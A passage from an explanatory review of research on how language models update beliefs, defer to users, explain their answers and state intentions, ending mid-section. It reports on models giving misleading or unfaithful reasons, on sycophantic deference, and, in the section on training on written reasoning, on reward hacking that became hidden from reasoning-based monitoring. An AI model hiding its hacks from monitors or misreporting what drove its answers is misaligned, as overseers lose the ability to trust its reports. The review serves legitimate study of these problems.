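BASIL also tests whether a user's opinion moves a model closer to the probability it should give, as calculated from the model's own prior and likelihoods. Suppose the model should give 80% after seeing the evidence but gives only 65%. If the user then states a belief in the outcome and the model goes up to 78%, its error falls from 15 points to 2. Atwell and colleagues call this a compensatory distortion, because social pressure has accidentally corrected the model's failure to use the evidence. A user's opinion reduced GPT-4o mini's average error by about 0.10 in cases where the model had updated too little, and increased it by the same amount where it had updated too much.

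Part of this result is arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high must increase its error. The experiment also showed that when the user's opinion raised low estimates, they seldom overshot by enough to cancel the gain in accuracy. The standard used to measure error doesn't include the opinion as evidence, so it counts even a justified response to the user as an error.

Models rarely state a probability in ordinary conversation, so *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) used other models to judge how strongly each user's message and each reply supported a claim. It used 349 factual claims on which a user was unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and excluded messages that contained new evidence. The score is the slope of the reply's log odds on the user's, multiplied by 100. At a score of 28, if a reply expressed 50% confidence in a claim when the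 user sounded undecided, it would express about 65% when the user sounded 90% sure.

Among current flagship models, GLM-5.2 scored 28 for deference to users and Claude Fable 5 scored about 0, so capable models don't have to defer strongly to users. The score doesn't measure whether Fable 5 is still open to good sources. All the models deferred more when the user gave them a task that took the claim for granted. Fable 5 rose to 19, and the highest flagship score was 70. A model may accept a premise for a task without believing it, but Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth clearly mattered, so a good assistant would have questioned the premise.

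### Seeing one's own first answer

A model's own earlier answers are also part of its context. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested their influence in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, using questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. After Gemma 3 12B answered, it read an invented answer presented as another model's, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, and then gave a final answer. In half of the conditions, they replaced its first answer with "xx". Unlike a person, who would remember answering, the model then had no trace of its choice. The researchers measured confidence from next-word probabilities, rescaled to match how often the model was right.

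Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When Gemma could see its answer and received no advice, it never changed it, and its confidence averaged 21 percentage points above an ideal observer's. With the answer hidden, the average difference was almost zero. Seeing the answer gave Gemma no new information, because it had produced that answer from the same question without reasoning.

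In an easier task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one, much as studies of choice blindness do with people. Gemma rejected the planted answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. The effect also depended on the answer being presented as Gemma's own. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, showing it made no significant difference. Another model's answer should have had more influence than Gemma's own, because only the other model's answer is new information.

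Opposing advice had too much influence. With the first answer hidden, it lowered Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice raised it by only 1.1 times the right amount. An ideal observer with 0.90 confidence in an answer would keep it if a source that is right 60% of the time disagreed. With advice of that accuracy, Gemma changed its answer half the time even when its confidence had been 0.92. When the adviser was right 50% of the time, which makes the advice worthless on a two-option question, Gemma still changed its answer half the time at a confidence of 0.77. As its initial confidence rose above these levels, Gemma quickly became unlikely to change its answer.

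Kumaran and colleagues think simple sycophancy doesn't fit this pattern, because a model that overvalues other people's views should also overvalue agreement. They propose two separate tendencies, one to stand by a visible choice and another to overreact to contradiction. Nearly all of Shapira and colleagues' evidence would also fit the second tendency, since the claims in their experiments contradicted the model's first answer. However, hints shifted the log odds in Guo and colleagues' small models by about the same amount whether the models already favoured the hinted option or thought it unlikely. The imbalance may therefore occur only in some models, or only in conversations where the model has already answered. GPT-4o behaved much like Gemma, but both models are now old.

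The result also matters for measuring confidence. One of the prompts in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its own previous answer and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. If other models resemble Gemma, they will report higher confidence with a prompt like this than with one that presents the same answer without saying whose it was.

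### Reasoning that confirms its starting point

A reasoning trace keeps a model's earlier statements in its context while it thinks, so reasoning might strengthen the model's initial leaning. The test for this relies on the martingale property, which means that a rational reasoner can't predict the direction of its next change of mind, because if you expect an hour of thought to make you more confident, you already have a reason to be more confident now.

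The earlier barometer example, with rain 70% likely and a fall before 80% of rainy days and 40% of dry ones, shows how the property follows from Bayes' theorem. There is a 68% chance that the barometer will fall, which should raise the credence to about 0.82, and a 32% chance that it won't, which should lower it to about 0.44. The average, weighted by those chances, is

0.68 × 0.82 + 0.32 × 0.44 ≈ 0.70

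which is the credence before anyone looked. Individual updates can be large, but they have to balance out.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. Across many questions, they fitted the line

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

and called the slope M the Martingale Score. It should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs which start high tend to rise relative to beliefs which start low, whatever the question. With M = 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 gains 0.06 on one that starts at 0.2 in a single step of reasoning, and the effect can build up over a long trace.

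The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference should accept a paper. A judge model read each step and estimated the belief it expressed. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling models to think critically barely helped, lowering the overall average from 0.075 with no instructions to 0.072. Having a model debate a copy of itself gave mixed results, and on forecasts most scores were slightly negative.

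A model can get a positive score without reasoning badly. If its first guesses are too close to 50%, so that events it rates at 60% happen 80% of the time, then reasoning that moves those guesses further from 50% will improve them. In forecasting, however, scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions, which suggests that overcautious first guesses were not the main cause of the positive scores. He and colleagues could not show the same link for paper reviews.

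The model may also have held the same view throughout but stated it more plainly at the end, and the judge may have mistaken this for growing confidence. Random mistakes by the judge are less of a worry, because misreading the starting belief would tend to lower the slope. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) found in a related test that when Llama-3.1-8B generated a series of answers to everyday questions, its average answer drifted at first and then settled, so some violations may be temporary. He and colleagues' finding may not extend to current reasoning models, because DeepSeek R1 was the only model in their main comparison that its developers had specifically trained to reason.

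### Changed answers and changed beliefs

A model's answer can change even when its credence doesn't. If a model assigns 55% credence to one option and 45% to the other, and samples its answers at those rates, two runs will disagree about half the time. Its credence in an option can also fall from 95% to 55% while its answer stays the same. The number of changed answers is therefore only a rough measure of how far a belief moved, even if the model is perfectly sincere.

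Another problem is that a model may not believe the answer it switches to. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its true belief, and calls it sycophantic lying if the model then switches to a user's preferred answer. But the users in that dataset introduce themselves as experts, for example as someone with a mathematics doctorate from Berkeley. An expert's view on a science question is evidence, so a model that switched may have been persuaded.

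According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, a model that gives way may have worked out the answer afresh, taken on a different role in the conversation, or revised a commitment. The paper uses the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's account of belief to show how much it takes to establish that a model has revised a commitment. On this account, to believe a claim is to give it a credence that stays above a threshold of at least one half under every supposition one doesn't already believe to be false.

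Suppose a model believes in this sense that the answer is A, and doesn't rule out that the user will object. Its credence in A given an objection is then already above one half, so if the user objects and the model updates by conditioning, it can't end up believing that A is false. When a model switches to the opposite answer, at least one assumption has failed. Perhaps the first answer didn't express a belief, the model didn't update by conditioning, or the second answer was insincere. We can't tell which from a transcript of the two answers.

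Further tests can help show whether a model that changes its answer has changed its mind. If the new answer appears only when the user is watching, it is probably a performance, but Shapira and colleagues found little sign of that using a private grader. Researchers can also check how the model uses its new answer. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) proposes that a belief should serve as an unconditional premise in further reasoning and guide action, whereas a working hypothesis guides only what to check next. If a model now agrees that Saturday will be dry but still books the hall in case of rain, that is weak evidence that it didn't change its mind, since a cautious host might book the hall with only a 30% chance of rain.

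### Evidence of one's own unreliability

A user who asks "Are you sure?" gives no opinion on the answer, but the question can still be evidence. If users ask it after 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, it triples the odds that the answer is wrong. A model that was 90% confident should then drop to 75% but still give the same answer. If users ask equally often after right and wrong answers, the question should not change the model's confidence.

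In philosophy, higher-order evidence is information about whether one's reasoning was sound. In Agolli's main example, an AI agent correctly infers from a program's source code that the program has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't name any error. The warning is wrong, but the agent can't know that.

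Philosophers disagree about what the agent should believe. On defeat views, the warning cancels the support that the code gave, so the agent should give up its conclusion. Otherwise it could dismiss any warning by pointing to the reasoning in question. On the right-reason view, the inference was sound, so the agent should keep its conclusion and reject the judgement that it reasoned badly. On level-splitting views, the agent can keep its conclusion while doubting its reasoning, because the code supports the conclusion and the warning supports the doubt.

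Agolli looks for the best policy over many cases. For example, an agent might have 1,000 conclusions that have each received a warning, 900 of them unsound and 100 sound. It gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses a point for keeping an unsound one, and scores zero for giving one up. The agent might also have an internal signal, comparable to a person's feeling of confidence, that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones.

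| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep those with the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 |

The agent should always give way unless it has a signal that is more than nine times as likely in sound cases as in unsound ones, because unsound cases outnumber sound ones by nine to one. Here the signal is 19 times as likely in sound cases, so giving way every time would ignore useful information.

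The process that judges the agent's reasoning may not have access to this signal. Agolli gives it a different clue, and it then judges 920 of the 1,000 cases correctly. Yet it rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of those rejections are wrong. Its overall accuracy is a poor predictor of its accuracy on these cases because the agent's signal has already filtered out most of the unsound conclusions. The rejected conclusions are still more likely to be unsound than the others the agent keeps, so Agolli recommends checking them before anyone relies on them.

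Instead of simply keeping or withdrawing a conclusion, a model can state how likely it is to be true. Agolli assumes for this example that sound conclusions are true and unsound ones false. On that assumption, a model that had only the warning to go on should be 10% confident, while one that could also use the signal should be 68% confident when the signal is present. A good warning should therefore usually lower a model's confidence, by an amount that depends on what else the model can detect about its own reasoning.

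Models' reports seem to leave out some of what the models encode about their errors. Agolli cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which a classifier that read one model's internal activity separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model itself and 0.5 for chance. But that classifier detected whether answers were correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. Agolli accepts that no study has yet measured a signal of sound reasoning, or found one that still guides a model after a credible warning.

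## Whether the reasons a model gives are the reasons that moved it

A model can change its credence by the right amount and still explain the change wrongly. Suppose the model planning the party reads that the barometer is falling and that a neighbour with a good record on the weather expects rain. It raises its stated chance of rain from 70% to 82% and gives the falling barometer as its reason. If removing the barometer reading leaves the figure at 82%, but removing the neighbour's opinion returns it to 70%, the model named the wrong evidence. A host who wanted to double-check the forecast would then look at the barometer when they should check the neighbour's record.

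An explanation is faithful if it names what influenced the answer. It can be unfaithful because the model produces it separately from the answer. When someone asks "why?", the model generates new text from a context that now includes its answer, and this computation may not draw on whatever produced the answer. The model can often construct a plausible reason from the question and answer alone, much as one person can explain another's choice.

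Looking at the clouds is enough for someone to report whether they believe it will rain, but it helps less with reporting why they believe it. It shows them which evidence is good, but not which evidence moved them. People, too, sometimes invent reasons for what they did.

### Inserting a known influence

Researchers can test a model's explanation by adding something to the prompt that is likely to change the answer. They ask the same question with and without the addition, find the cases where the answer changed, and check whether the explanation mentions the addition. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) is an early study that did this with biasing hints. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel et al., 2026) cites it as evidence that models' explanations leave out features that influenced their answers.

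The same problem appears in more recent small models. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) added the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" to 2,116 multiple-choice questions, where X was always wrong. Without the sentence, three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters chose X about 22% of the time. Adding it raised that rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to complete an explanation that began "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

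Following an expert can be reasonable, so these models may have been right to change their answers. Their explanations were still misleading, because a reader would think the models had worked out the answer from the question.

When an explanation leaves out the expert's opinion, the process that writes it may not use that opinion, or may use it without naming it. The text would be the same either way, so Eftekharizadeh examined the networks' internal activity to find out which was happening. In one model, a pattern of activity tracked which option the expert had named, and altering that pattern affected the explanation. But altering a pattern fitted to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's choice, produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Most of the effect therefore came simply from disturbing the network, and the question remains open.

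Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that it influenced the answer either, since a model could mention every hint it reads. Researchers therefore need to test cases where the hint made no difference, so a faithful explanation would leave it out. The method also covers only the influences that someone thought to insert, whereas most explanations cite something already in the question.

### Removing the reason the model gives

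When a model cites a reason that was already in the question, researchers can delete or neutralise it and ask again. If the model says it expects rain because of the barometer, they remove the barometer reading and see whether the model's stated chance of rain falls. A drop shows only that the reading made some difference. Something the model didn't mention may have mattered more, so researchers also have to try removing other items.

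The result is harder to interpret when removing a reason doesn't change the plan. If a satellite image and the barometer each give enough reason to move the party indoors, removing only one of them won't change the plan, even if the model used both. Asking the model for a probability instead of a plan helps, because the probability can fall a little even when the decision stays the same.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni used thousands of a model's choices to infer how much weight it usually gave each consideration, then compared those weights with the reasons the model gave.

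Each problem offered two options, rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In one version, the options were drugs rated on efficacy, adherence (how well patients keep to the treatment), safety and durability, and the aim was the best outcome for patients over five years. Other versions used public policies and software. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model had to choose an option and name the attribute that was most important to its choice.

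The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with more and less reasoning. For each model, reasoning setting and subject, they collected 4,800 choices on 400 problems, varying the order of the attributes and of the options. They then fitted a logistic model, a standard formula for predicting a choice between two options:

log [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ β_f × d_f

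Here p is the probability of choosing option A, and d_f is A's advantage over B on attribute f, with low counting as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1. The weight β_f measures how strongly the attribute affects the choice, and β₀ measures any general preference for whichever option is labeled A.

The table works through one choice with invented weights and no preference for either label.

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference (d) | Weight (β) | Contribution |
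|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium | +1 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Adherence | medium | high | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Safety | low | high | −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| Durability | medium | low | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The contributions add up to −0.5, which gives p = 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 0.38, so the formula predicts drug B. Safety contributes most towards B, which makes it the inferred reason. Efficacy has a larger weight, but the drugs differ less on it. If the model answers "B. Adherence", its choice matches the prediction, but its stated reason differs from the inferred one.

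On 100 new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. Giving every attribute equal weight predicted 69.2%, so the fitted weights captured something about how the models choose. The attribute a model named matched the inferred one 61.0% of the time. Agreement ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano with little reasoning on software problems to 85% for GPT-5-mini with more reasoning on policy problems. The researchers also asked each model, in a separate chat, to score how decisive each attribute was. The highest-scoring attribute matched the inferred one about as often (61.3%).

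The 61% figure is hard to interpret. Freedman and Toni inferred the reason from the option the formula predicted, even when the model had chosen the other one. In those cases, about a fifth of the total, a model that gave a reason favouring its own choice could not match the inferred reason. If models always gave such reasons, they matched in about 76% of the cases where the formula predicted the choice correctly. But some matches were probably luck, because an option could be better on at most three attributes, and sometimes on only one.

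### Whether the inferred reasons are the real ones

Freedman and Toni acknowledge that their formula is only a reconstruction, so a mismatch with a model's stated reasons could be an error in the formula. For example, it gives each attribute the same weight in every problem and counts a step from low to medium as much as a step from medium to high. They tried two more flexible formulas, one of which estimated each combination of differences largely separately. These identified the same main attribute as the original in 96% and 93% of cases, and matched the models' stated reasons about as often as the original did.

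Some of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes were nearly equal. The researchers ranked the choices by the gap between the top attribute and the next one, this time taking the inferred reason from the option the model had chosen. The stated and inferred reasons differed 42% of the time in the quarter of choices with the smallest gaps and 11% of the time in the quarter with the largest. Naming the second of two nearly equal reasons is a small error, but 11% is too high a rate to be explained by near-ties.

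The best evidence for the formula comes from changing the attributes. In the worked example, setting safety to medium for both drugs removes safety's −1.8 contribution and raises the probability of choosing A to 0.79, so the choice should switch. Doing the same for adherence raises the probability only to 0.48, so the model should still narrowly prefer B. Freedman and Toni ran this test on 314 cases in which the stated and inferred reasons differed. Neutralising the inferred attribute changed the choice 59.6% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the attribute the model had named.

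Even 30.6% may overstate the influence of the stated reasons. In the main experiment, models chose different options about 27% of the time between two reordered or resampled versions of the same problem, so many of these switches could be due to chance. The models didn't name attributes at random, though. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

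The objection still has some force for individual choices, because the weights describe a tendency over thousands of them. A model that usually gives safety the most weight could have chosen B for its adherence on one occasion, and the formula would not show this. The study is therefore good evidence that models often misreport what generally drives their choices in simple problems like these, but weaker evidence that any particular explanation is false.

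### The smallest edit that would change the answer

Researchers can also ask a model what would have changed its answer. After the model classifies a film review as positive, they ask it to make the smallest edit that would lead it to call the review negative, then give it the edited review to classify. If the label doesn't change, the model was wrong about what its answer depended on.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters. The tasks were judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models succeeded much more often. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and each doubling in size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the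 label.

Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that human readers had marked as evidence for the original label (a correlation of 0.78). But agreement with human readers is a poor measure of faithfulness. When the researchers told models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and closer to the human markings, but they changed the label less often, so they were less accurate explanations of the model's own behaviour.

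A model can pass this test by knowing how language works, without knowing anything particular to itself, because changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would alter almost any reader's verdict on a review. Larger models may simply be better editors. Comparing how often a model's own edits and another model's edits of the same reviews change the first model's verdict would help separate self-knowledge from editing skill, because self-knowledge should give the first model an advantage. An edit can also change the verdict while being larger than necessary. Most edits in the study stayed close to the original text, but the researchers did not check whether smaller ones would have worked.

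### Planting errors in a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace can help produce a model's answer as well as explain it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes too. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models this way on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law.

Each model first solved a problem normally. The researchers then started its reasoning trace with a flawed argument for a different conclusion, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue. Another model, o3, judged which conclusion each part of the output supported. To count as faithful, a model had to meet two conditions:

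- In both runs, its reasoning and its answer had to support the same conclusion, or the text had to identify the earlier step that justified a change.
- The planted argument had to change the conclusion of either the later reasoning or the answer.

The models failed in 49.7% of cases. Qwen3-32B did best, with 73% of its outputs counting as faithful, and Magistral-Small did worst, with 26%. In most failures, the model changed its conclusion after the planted argument without explaining why. For example, a model might continue from a faulty calculation but then give the correct answer without pointing out the fault. Such unexplained changes were especially common in code and mathematics, where only 24% and 28% of outputs were faithful, compared with 70% in law. Accuracy was almost unrelated to faithfulness once the researchers allowed for differences between models and tasks.

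A model that openly identifies the planted error and returns to its original answer fails the test, because neither its later reasoning nor its answer has changed, even though this is what a careful reasoner should do. A model may also treat planted text differently from its own reasoning. For these reasons, the 49.7% doesn't mean that half of all reasoning traces are misleading. The unexplained corrections are more worrying, because they show that whatever determined the answer need not appear in the trace.

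Han and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs it produces, lowered the share of faithful outputs in two models that had already learned from example solutions. The share fell from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Reinforcement learning without the example solutions made almost no difference to MiMo-7B. The researchers suggest that these rewards mostly depend on a correct final answer and a suitable format, and so do little to keep a model's argument consistent with its answer. They also scored four models' outputs with one publicly available reward for step-by-step reasoning, and inconsistent outputs scored slightly higher on average than consistent ones.

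### Training models to name what moved them

If existing rewards neglect faithfulness, developers could reward it directly. Cheah and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, using inserted text whose effect on the models' answers they could measure. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan did this to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is added, the answer changes to taking credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy because it changed the answer, but should leave it out if the answer had stayed the same.

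The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The researchers scored a whole set of explanations by calculating the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Insertions changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model could not get a good score by mentioning all of them or none.

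The correlation rose from near zero to as high as 0.664. At 0.664, if a model mentions half of the insertions, mention and influence agree in about 83% of cases. For random words like "secretly", the correlation reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. The correlation also improved on question sets that the models had not trained on.

What the models learned carried over much less between kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama scored only 0.178 on hints such as a teacher's opinion about the answer, and Qwen showed no transfer to hints. Training on hints did not transfer to random words in either model. A developer who wanted generally faithful explanations might therefore have to train on many kinds of influence, and could still miss some that nobody had thought of.

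The researchers also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became much better at recognising this influence when asked, but they still left it out of their explanations.

Some of the gain from rewarding explanations may not reflect better explanations. The researchers measured which insertions changed each model's answers before training began, and didn't repeat the measurement as the model changed. During training, a model's answers could have shifted to fit those old labels, which would raise the correlation even if the model got no better at recognizing what influenced its answers. Training also made explanations shorter, particularly when they did not mention the insertion, so readers may learn less about the other reasons for an answer.

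### Training on the written reasoning itself

Rewards can also make written reasons less faithful. The evidence comes from a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google looked for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the marking) in a small run that was not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning.

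| Change over the run | Result |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that go with hacking | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored the run by counting words about hacking would have concluded that the problem was shrinking, when it was probably growing. If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number not mentioned in the reasoning would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

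In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the drop in mentions. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a production model, but it shows that training can change what a model writes about its conduct without improving the conduct.

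## What a stated intention should respond to

When a model says "I will book the hall", it states an intention, which, unlike a forecast of its own conduct, rests on reasons for and against acting. There is no formula for how much new information should change an intention, but philosophers have described what it should respond to with a small set of norms. Many of these come from Michael Bratman, who developed them partly with two AI researchers as a design for artificial agents. Experimenters can use the norms because each one specifies how a plan should change when circumstances change in a particular way.

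### Four norms for an agent with plans

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that thinking takes time. An agent that constantly reweighed every option would still be deliberating when the facts it relied on had changed. Plans reduce the number of options it has to weigh. Once it has decided to attend a meeting, for example, it can ignore options that would keep it away and think only about how to get there.

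Suppose the party-planning model can send messages and make payments, and it has stated that it will book the hall for Saturday.

| Norm | New fact | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the act possible | The hall has closed for repairs | Give up the plan to book it |
| Keep plans consistent | The agent also plans to spend the whole budget on food | Change one of the two plans |
| Choose the means | The hall wants a deposit by Thursday | Plan to pay it in time, or give up the booking |
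| Hold steady | A slightly prettier hall becomes free | Keep the plan |

An agent can believe an act is possible without expecting to succeed. Donald Davidson held that nobody can intend what they believe to be impossible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). Other philosophers go further and hold that anyone who intends to do something believes they will do it, which would explain why "I intend to go, but I might not" sounds odd. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, doesn't require that belief. A video game player may doubt that they will hit a difficult target and still intend to hit it without being inconsistent. On this view, an agent with a 30% chance of getting the hall can intend to book it, though it ought to tell the host that the chance is 30%.

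Intentions, unlike desires, should be consistent with one another. A rational person can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one, but can't rationally intend to do both. Trying for two incompatible goals can still be sensible. Suppose someone plays two games at once, one with each hand, knowing that the machines will shut down if both targets are about to be hit. Aiming at both targets can make sense because it raises the chance of hitting one. Bratman therefore concludes that the player intends only to try for each. Likewise, an agent may ask two halls about the same Saturday, but it shouldn't tell both that it will take the room.

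Plans usually start out incomplete, and this is not a fault. The agent can choose the hall today and decide how to pay for it tomorrow, as long as it does so before it is too late. If a necessary step is missing, the agent can either add the step or give up the goal. Bratman later adopted this reading, on which the fault is the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary, and not intending that means.

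An agent can hold to its plans more or less firmly. The agent that Bratman and colleagues describe reconsiders a plan only when a new option meets certain conditions. If the conditions are too easy to meet, the agent keeps deliberating and gains little from having planned, but if they are too hard, it keeps its plan to use the hall even after a flood. The right conditions depend on the agent's surroundings, so it can be hard to judge whether a single change of plan was right.

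Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deny that these are separate requirements and call them a myth. They think an agent that forgets the deposit goes wrong only by failing to do something it had good reason to do. The host ends up without a hall on either account, and a researcher would run much the same test.

### Rewards for having an intention

A reward for saying there is a 90% chance of rain gives nobody a reason to think rain more likely. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) shows that, similarly, a reward for intending to do something gives you no reason to do it. In its example, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, the money will arrive in the morning,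 and you may then change your mind.

The million is harder to win than it looks, because you know that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and that drinking will gain you nothing. If at midnight you are planning to skip the drink, you don't intend to drink it. The contract also rules out tricks, such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a hitman to kill you if you refuse. Hiring the hitman would have worked, because the threat would have given you a reason to drink.

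Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself. The million is a reason to intend to drink, but not a reason to drink. Just as evidence limits what we can believe, Kavka wrote, "our intentions are constrained by our reasons for action."

*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that most philosophers agree an ordinary rational person couldn't form the intention to drink the toxin simply by deciding to. *On the Rationalist* (2009) examines a dissenting view, on which the intention is rational because of what a person can expect to gain from it. Defenders of this view must also show that there is a reason to drink and that it outweighs the reasons not to, which is difficult when the money has already arrived.

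Without a scanner like Kavka's, a billionaire would have to rely on what a model wrote, and a model can easily write "I will drink the toxin" without intending to. Researchers could still run a version of the test. Suppose an AI agent is arranging catering for a host, and a bad caterer will pay the host $50 tonight if the agent intends to use that caterer on Saturday, with no penalty for switching later. If the agent announces the intention but keeps its order with the usual caterer, the offer has changed only what the agent says. If it cancels the usual caterer, it has probably treated a reward for intending to use the bad caterer as a reason to use it.

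### Testing what an action is for

A stated intention often includes a purpose, as in "I will book the hall to keep the guests dry." Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a way to test the purpose. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it once the outcome was certain anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow without her. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire. He would still light it if the car were sure to burn anyway, so destroying the car was only a side effect. The condition is

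value of the chosen action ≤ value of an alternative, with the outcome made certain

Suppose it is sure to rain on Saturday. Dry guests are worth $100 to the host, the use of a kitchen is worth $50, and the hall provides both for $30. Booking the hall would also leave a choir without its rehearsal room. The agent knows this but is indifferent to it.

| Certain to happen anyway | Value of booking | Value of not booking |
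|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $120 | $0 |
| The choir loses its room | $120 | $0 |
| The host has a kitchen | $120 | $50 |
| The guests stay dry | $120 | $100 |
| Dry guests and a kitchen | $120 | $150 |

Not booking becomes the better choice only in the last row. Each benefit alone is worth more than $30, so guaranteeing just one still leaves the agent with a reason to book. Under Ward and colleagues' full definition, an agent intends a set of outcomes if guaranteeing all of them would make an alternative at least as good, and no smaller set would be enough. The agent therefore intends both the dry guests and the kitchen, but not the choir's loss. A researcher who guaranteed only dry guests would see the agent book the hall anyway, and might wrongly conclude that rain did not influence the decision.

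These calculations require the agent's values, which researchers can't observe directly in a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version based on behaviour, in which researchers make the outcome certain and check whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always does what is best for it and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. The behavioural version can reveal that a system has learned a different goal from the one its designers wanted. In one video game, a program learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where there was always a coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end, so it had not been going there for the coin.

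Researchers apply the test to a language model by writing the guarantee into the prompt. In one example, a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user to seek help. In another example, GPT-4 had the goal of making a user say "banana". It dropped hints, stopped when the user said the word, and carried on when the user said "apple" instead. When the prompt stated that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey" as a means to its goal.

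The method can also give absurd results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions so that the user would learn to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have helped GPT-4 identify the text, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against avoiding harm. Because an added sentence can have effects besides guaranteeing an outcome, a fair test also needs control sentences that mention the same subject without guaranteeing that outcome. These demonstrations were individual exchanges with an old model, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how often models act for the purposes they state.

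The definition covers only the purpose of an action, but the same approach works for a stated plan. If the agent says it will book the hall to keep the guests dry, a researcher can mention that a neighbour has lent the host a large marquee and ask for the plan again. If the agent still plans to book the hall, its stated purpose was at best incomplete.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

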